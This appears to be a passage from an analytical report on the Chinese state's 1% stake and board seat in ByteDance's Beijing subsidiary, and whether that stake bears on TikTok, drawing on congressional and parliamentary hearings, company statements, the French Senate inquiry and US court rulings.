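In May 2022, before the letter, the unit changed its name from Beijing ByteDance Technology to Beijing Douyin Information Service. A person with direct knowledge of the company's internal discussions told The Information that the change was meant to reduce confusion between the Chinese company and the offshore parent. ByteDance had repeatedly said the two were separate but had not persuaded its critics.

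Two people briefed on the name change told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that executives wanted to distance the China operations, and Wu Shugang, from ByteDance's global products. TikTok said in its letter to the senators that the group had renamed several Chinese companies to make its names more consistent.

All three reasons could be true. The old name did mislead people, as the House hearing of March 2023 later showed. But TikTok also tried to distance itself from China in its public relations. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites a leaked messaging document that told staff to "downplay the China association". Her paper is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the record* (2023).

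In January 2023 ByteDance told the Financial Times that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". Outsiders can at least partly check the claim about ownership against company records, but not the one about visibility, which depends on what the unit's directors and managers learn from colleagues elsewhere in the group.

### The structure chart and the House hearing

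On 15 March 2023, ByteDance posted a structure chart that marked 1% of the Beijing unit as belonging to "China State-Owned Enterprises". Chew was due to testify before the House Energy and Commerce Committee eight days later. A spokesperson told Oreskovic that the company wanted to inform visitors to its website, and linked the timing to the company's 11th anniversary.

An earlier chart, dated June 2020, did not explicitly mention state-owned enterprises, but the stake entered the register only in April 2021, so the omission is not evidence of concealment. ByteDance took the old chart down in early 2021, months before the first press reports about the stake, so the removal cannot have been a response to them. As a result, the company had no public chart of its structure when the news broke.

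The committee's memo for the hearing called the Beijing subsidiary by its old name and treated it as the same company as ByteDance Ltd. ByteDance's spokesperson objected that the subsidiary had never been the parent company.

There was similar confusion at the hearing. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked whether Wu was a board member of Beijing ByteDance Technology and a CAC official, and Chew replied "I believe so" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). She then placed Wu among people "at the highest levels of leadership at ByteDance", although Wu's known seat is at the subsidiary. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said that the Party controlled a ByteDance board seat through a golden share in the company. Chew answered that this was "not correct", and that the share was in a subsidiary serving only the Chinese business.

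Chew was right about where the stake is. Frederick's paper, which another member entered into the record, also correctly places it in the "main domestic subsidiary". But she uses the stake to support a claim that Chinese officials are embedded in TikTok's parent company.

The critics had a better argument that did not depend on this mistake. Representative Kelly Armstrong asked whether the "corporate group" in TikTok's privacy policy included ByteDance. Chew responded by talking about the subsidiary with the state shareholder, and said TikTok had cut off that subsidiary's employees from US data. When Crenshaw asked the same question, Chew began a similar answer, then agreed that ByteDance was part of the group. His assurance covered only one subsidiary's employees, so it did not address Armstrong's concern about what other ByteDance employees in China could see.

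TikTok (2023) gave a longer account of its position on 17 April, on a web page of "myths" and "facts" for Australian readers. One of the "myths" is that the Chinese government has a golden share in ByteDance Ltd. TikTok acknowledges the 1% stake in the subsidiary, calls it a common arrangement for news platforms in China, and says it "has no bearing on" operations outside China, including TikTok. Another entry denies that any official sits on ByteDance's board. It lists the parent's five directors but, like the 2022 letter, does not mention the state's director at the Beijing unit. The American version, TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact*, adds that the unit's employees cannot use US user databases, "with no exceptions". In 2021 Beckerman had declined to say whether the unit belonged to the group that could receive such data.

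### Why would 1% merit a board seat?

On 18 October 2023, Canadian member of parliament Parm Bains put this question to two TikTok public-policy staff at a hearing of the House of Commons ethics committee. Steve de Eyre, who handled government affairs in Canada, said "my understanding is that's a local law". According to the House of Commons record, he also said that the Beijing subsidiary had no oversight of TikTok, that its employees could not access TikTok user data, and that it was "not above TikTok in the org chart".

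De Eyre explained why the seat should not matter to TikTok users, but not why such a small shareholder had one. A 1% shareholder would not ordinarily get a third of a company's board. The most likely explanation is that the state investors followed the media regulator's 2016 advice and asked for a seat.

The company repeated its position in March 2024, telling the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the stake was a common arrangement with no bearing on TikTok (Cercone, 2024, *Who owns TikTok's parent company?*). No company statement about the stake from 2025 or 2026 is known.

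### Does the state own part of ByteDance Ltd.?

Chinese company records and ByteDance's chart both show WangTouZhongWen's 1% stake in the Beijing subsidiary. That stake gives WangTouZhongWen no share in the parent company, and there is no evidence of a golden share there.

The evidence for the wider claim that no state body owns any of ByteDance Ltd. comes largely from the company itself. TikTok says that global institutional investors own about 60% of the parent, its founder 20% and employees 20%, but it names only some of the investors. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told Cercone that the ownership of a private company like this "is not possible to verify". She added that ByteDance's disclosures to American courts, to funders and in Chinese government documents also gave the 60% figure.

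The French Senate's *TikTok's Tactics*, which summarises a 2023 inquiry, describes ByteDance Ltd. as "partly owned by a Chinese fund" but does not name the fund. That description would contradict ByteDance's account only if the fund were state-owned.

### Does Chinese law require the stake?

The company has described the legal position in different ways.

| Date | Statement | What it presents as required |
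|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | ByteDance to Yang and Goh | Licences, under "local law" |
| June 2022 | TikTok's letter to senators | The 1% stake, as "necessary" for a news licence |
| April 2023 | TikTok's "myths" page | Licences, under Chinese law, with the stake as a consequence |
| October 2023 | De Eyre to Canadian MPs | The arrangement itself, as "a local law" |

The August 2021 statement is the easiest to support, because the 2017 rules require a licence for online news. Those rules do not make a state shareholding a condition of the licence, so De Eyre's answer goes further than the published law, though more detailed, unpublished CAC rules could support it.

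The June 2022 wording may accurately describe practice, if the CAC would not license Douyin and Toutiao without the stake. But a regulator's condition is different from a legal requirement that applies to every company. The difference matters for Bains's question because a regulator using its discretion could also have asked for the board seat and the veto over the editor-in-chief.

### Does the stake have any bearing on TikTok?

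The state's formal rights apply only to the Beijing unit, and its director's veto over the editor-in-chief covers only the Chinese platforms. When Crenshaw pointed out that this editor, Zhang Fuping, was also ByteDance's Party secretary, Chew replied that Zhang worked on the Chinese business, not on TikTok. No published charter provision gives the state's director a vote on TikTok's managers, content rules or user data.

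The French Senate inquiry makes the strongest case that the stake still matters to TikTok. It found that TikTok needs technology, patents and engineers from "the Beijing-based subsidiary", and said the Chinese authorities closely control that subsidiary through their golden share. If so, a director with a say over the subsidiary's investments could influence technology that TikTok depends on.

TikTok's 2022 letter supports part of this argument. In it, TikTok said that ByteDance developed the algorithms for both Douyin and TikTok, and that the two apps share some basic technology, though TikTok's algorithm and its deployment are separate. TikTok also said that ByteDance engineers around the world may help develop its algorithms.

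The French summary does not show that the engineers and patents belong to the company in which the state holds 1%. It refers to "Chinese subsidiaries" in the plural and then to a single one in Beijing, but ByteDance has several companies in China and renamed more than one of them in 2022. The summary's reading of the corporate structure also calls for caution because it suggests that ByteDance Ltd. is itself a VIE, a term that normally refers to the Chinese company under contract.

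Employment contracts and patent registrations could show which company the engineers work for. If it is a sister company, Wu has no vote on what they do. If it is the Beijing unit, the stake is at least indirectly connected to TikTok, although the other two directors could probably still outvote Wu on technology and investment.

If Wei's sources were right that TikTok's algorithm was part of the motive for the stake, officials may also have seen more of a connection than the company does. That would not show that the stake gave the government any say over the algorithm, but it would be hard to reconcile with the phrase "no bearing". The narrower claim in the 2022 letter, that the state has no rights in TikTok's chain of ownership, fits the evidence better.

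### Channels that exist without the stake

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. It applies to ByteDance's companies and employees in China regardless of who owns the companies' shares. In June 2023 two US senators asked whether the law could compel ByteDance or TikTok to hand over American users' data stored in China. TikTok (2023) replied that the Chinese government had never asked for such data and that TikTok would not provide it. The reply did not address whether the law could compel ByteDance to do so.

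David Lieber, the other TikTok witness in Canada, called Chinese government access "a theoretical concern". But he also said it would be irresponsible to give categorical guarantees about what governments can do, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #85 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

Shared staff and software are a more everyday link between TikTok and ByteDance. TikTok told senators in 2022 that employees in China could get access to US user data if a US-based security team approved. It was then moving this data to servers run by the American firm Oracle under a plan called Project Texas, but it still expected some staff in China to see public videos, comments and other data it considered non-sensitive. TikTok's employees also used Lark, a ByteDance workplace tool, for messages and help with users' accounts.

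TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact* acknowledges that ByteDance employees misused TikTok data to try to find out who had leaked information to journalists. The employees worked in internal audit, and Cercone notes that there was no evidence that the Chinese government compelled them. The episode shows that ByteDance staff could reach sensitive data without the involvement of the state's director.

Political pressure on ByteDance also predates the stake. The French Senate notes that the founder, Zhang Yiming, had to issue a public "self-criticism" in 2018. In September 2020, a US Justice Department filing quoted by Frederick described an internal Party committee that gave the Party influence at ByteDance. WangTouZhongWen's shareholding was registered seven months later.

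The main American court case also centred on these other channels. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a law that would bar app stores and hosting companies in the United States from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance divested it. The ruling, *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), includes an overview of ByteDance's corporate structure because the judges considered Chinese control "central to this case". The overview covers the Cayman parent, Zhang's 21% holding and TikTok's close integration with ByteDance, but does not mention the golden share.

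The law names ByteDance and TikTok, so the case did not depend on the golden share. Other companies count as foreign-controlled under the law if they are based in an adversary country such as China, if people or companies based there hold at least 20% of them, or if they are under the direction of such people or companies. A 1% stake in TikTok's sister company would fall far short of the 20% threshold.

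### What the 2026 joint venture changes

In January 2026 TikTok set up a joint venture to oversee data security and local operations in the United States. Lv (2026) reports in *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* that ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the 20% in the law's definition. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, and most of the seven board members are American.

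The joint venture puts another company, with outside shareholders, between ByteDance and the work of securing American users' data. It should weaken the links through shared staff and software more than it affects the golden share, which gave the state no formal rights over TikTok. The separation is incomplete because ByteDance still wholly owns the US entities that run advertising, e-commerce and marketing and connect the American app to the global one. The joint venture covers only the United States, so it does not change TikTok's ties to ByteDance in other countries or the state's position in the Beijing unit.
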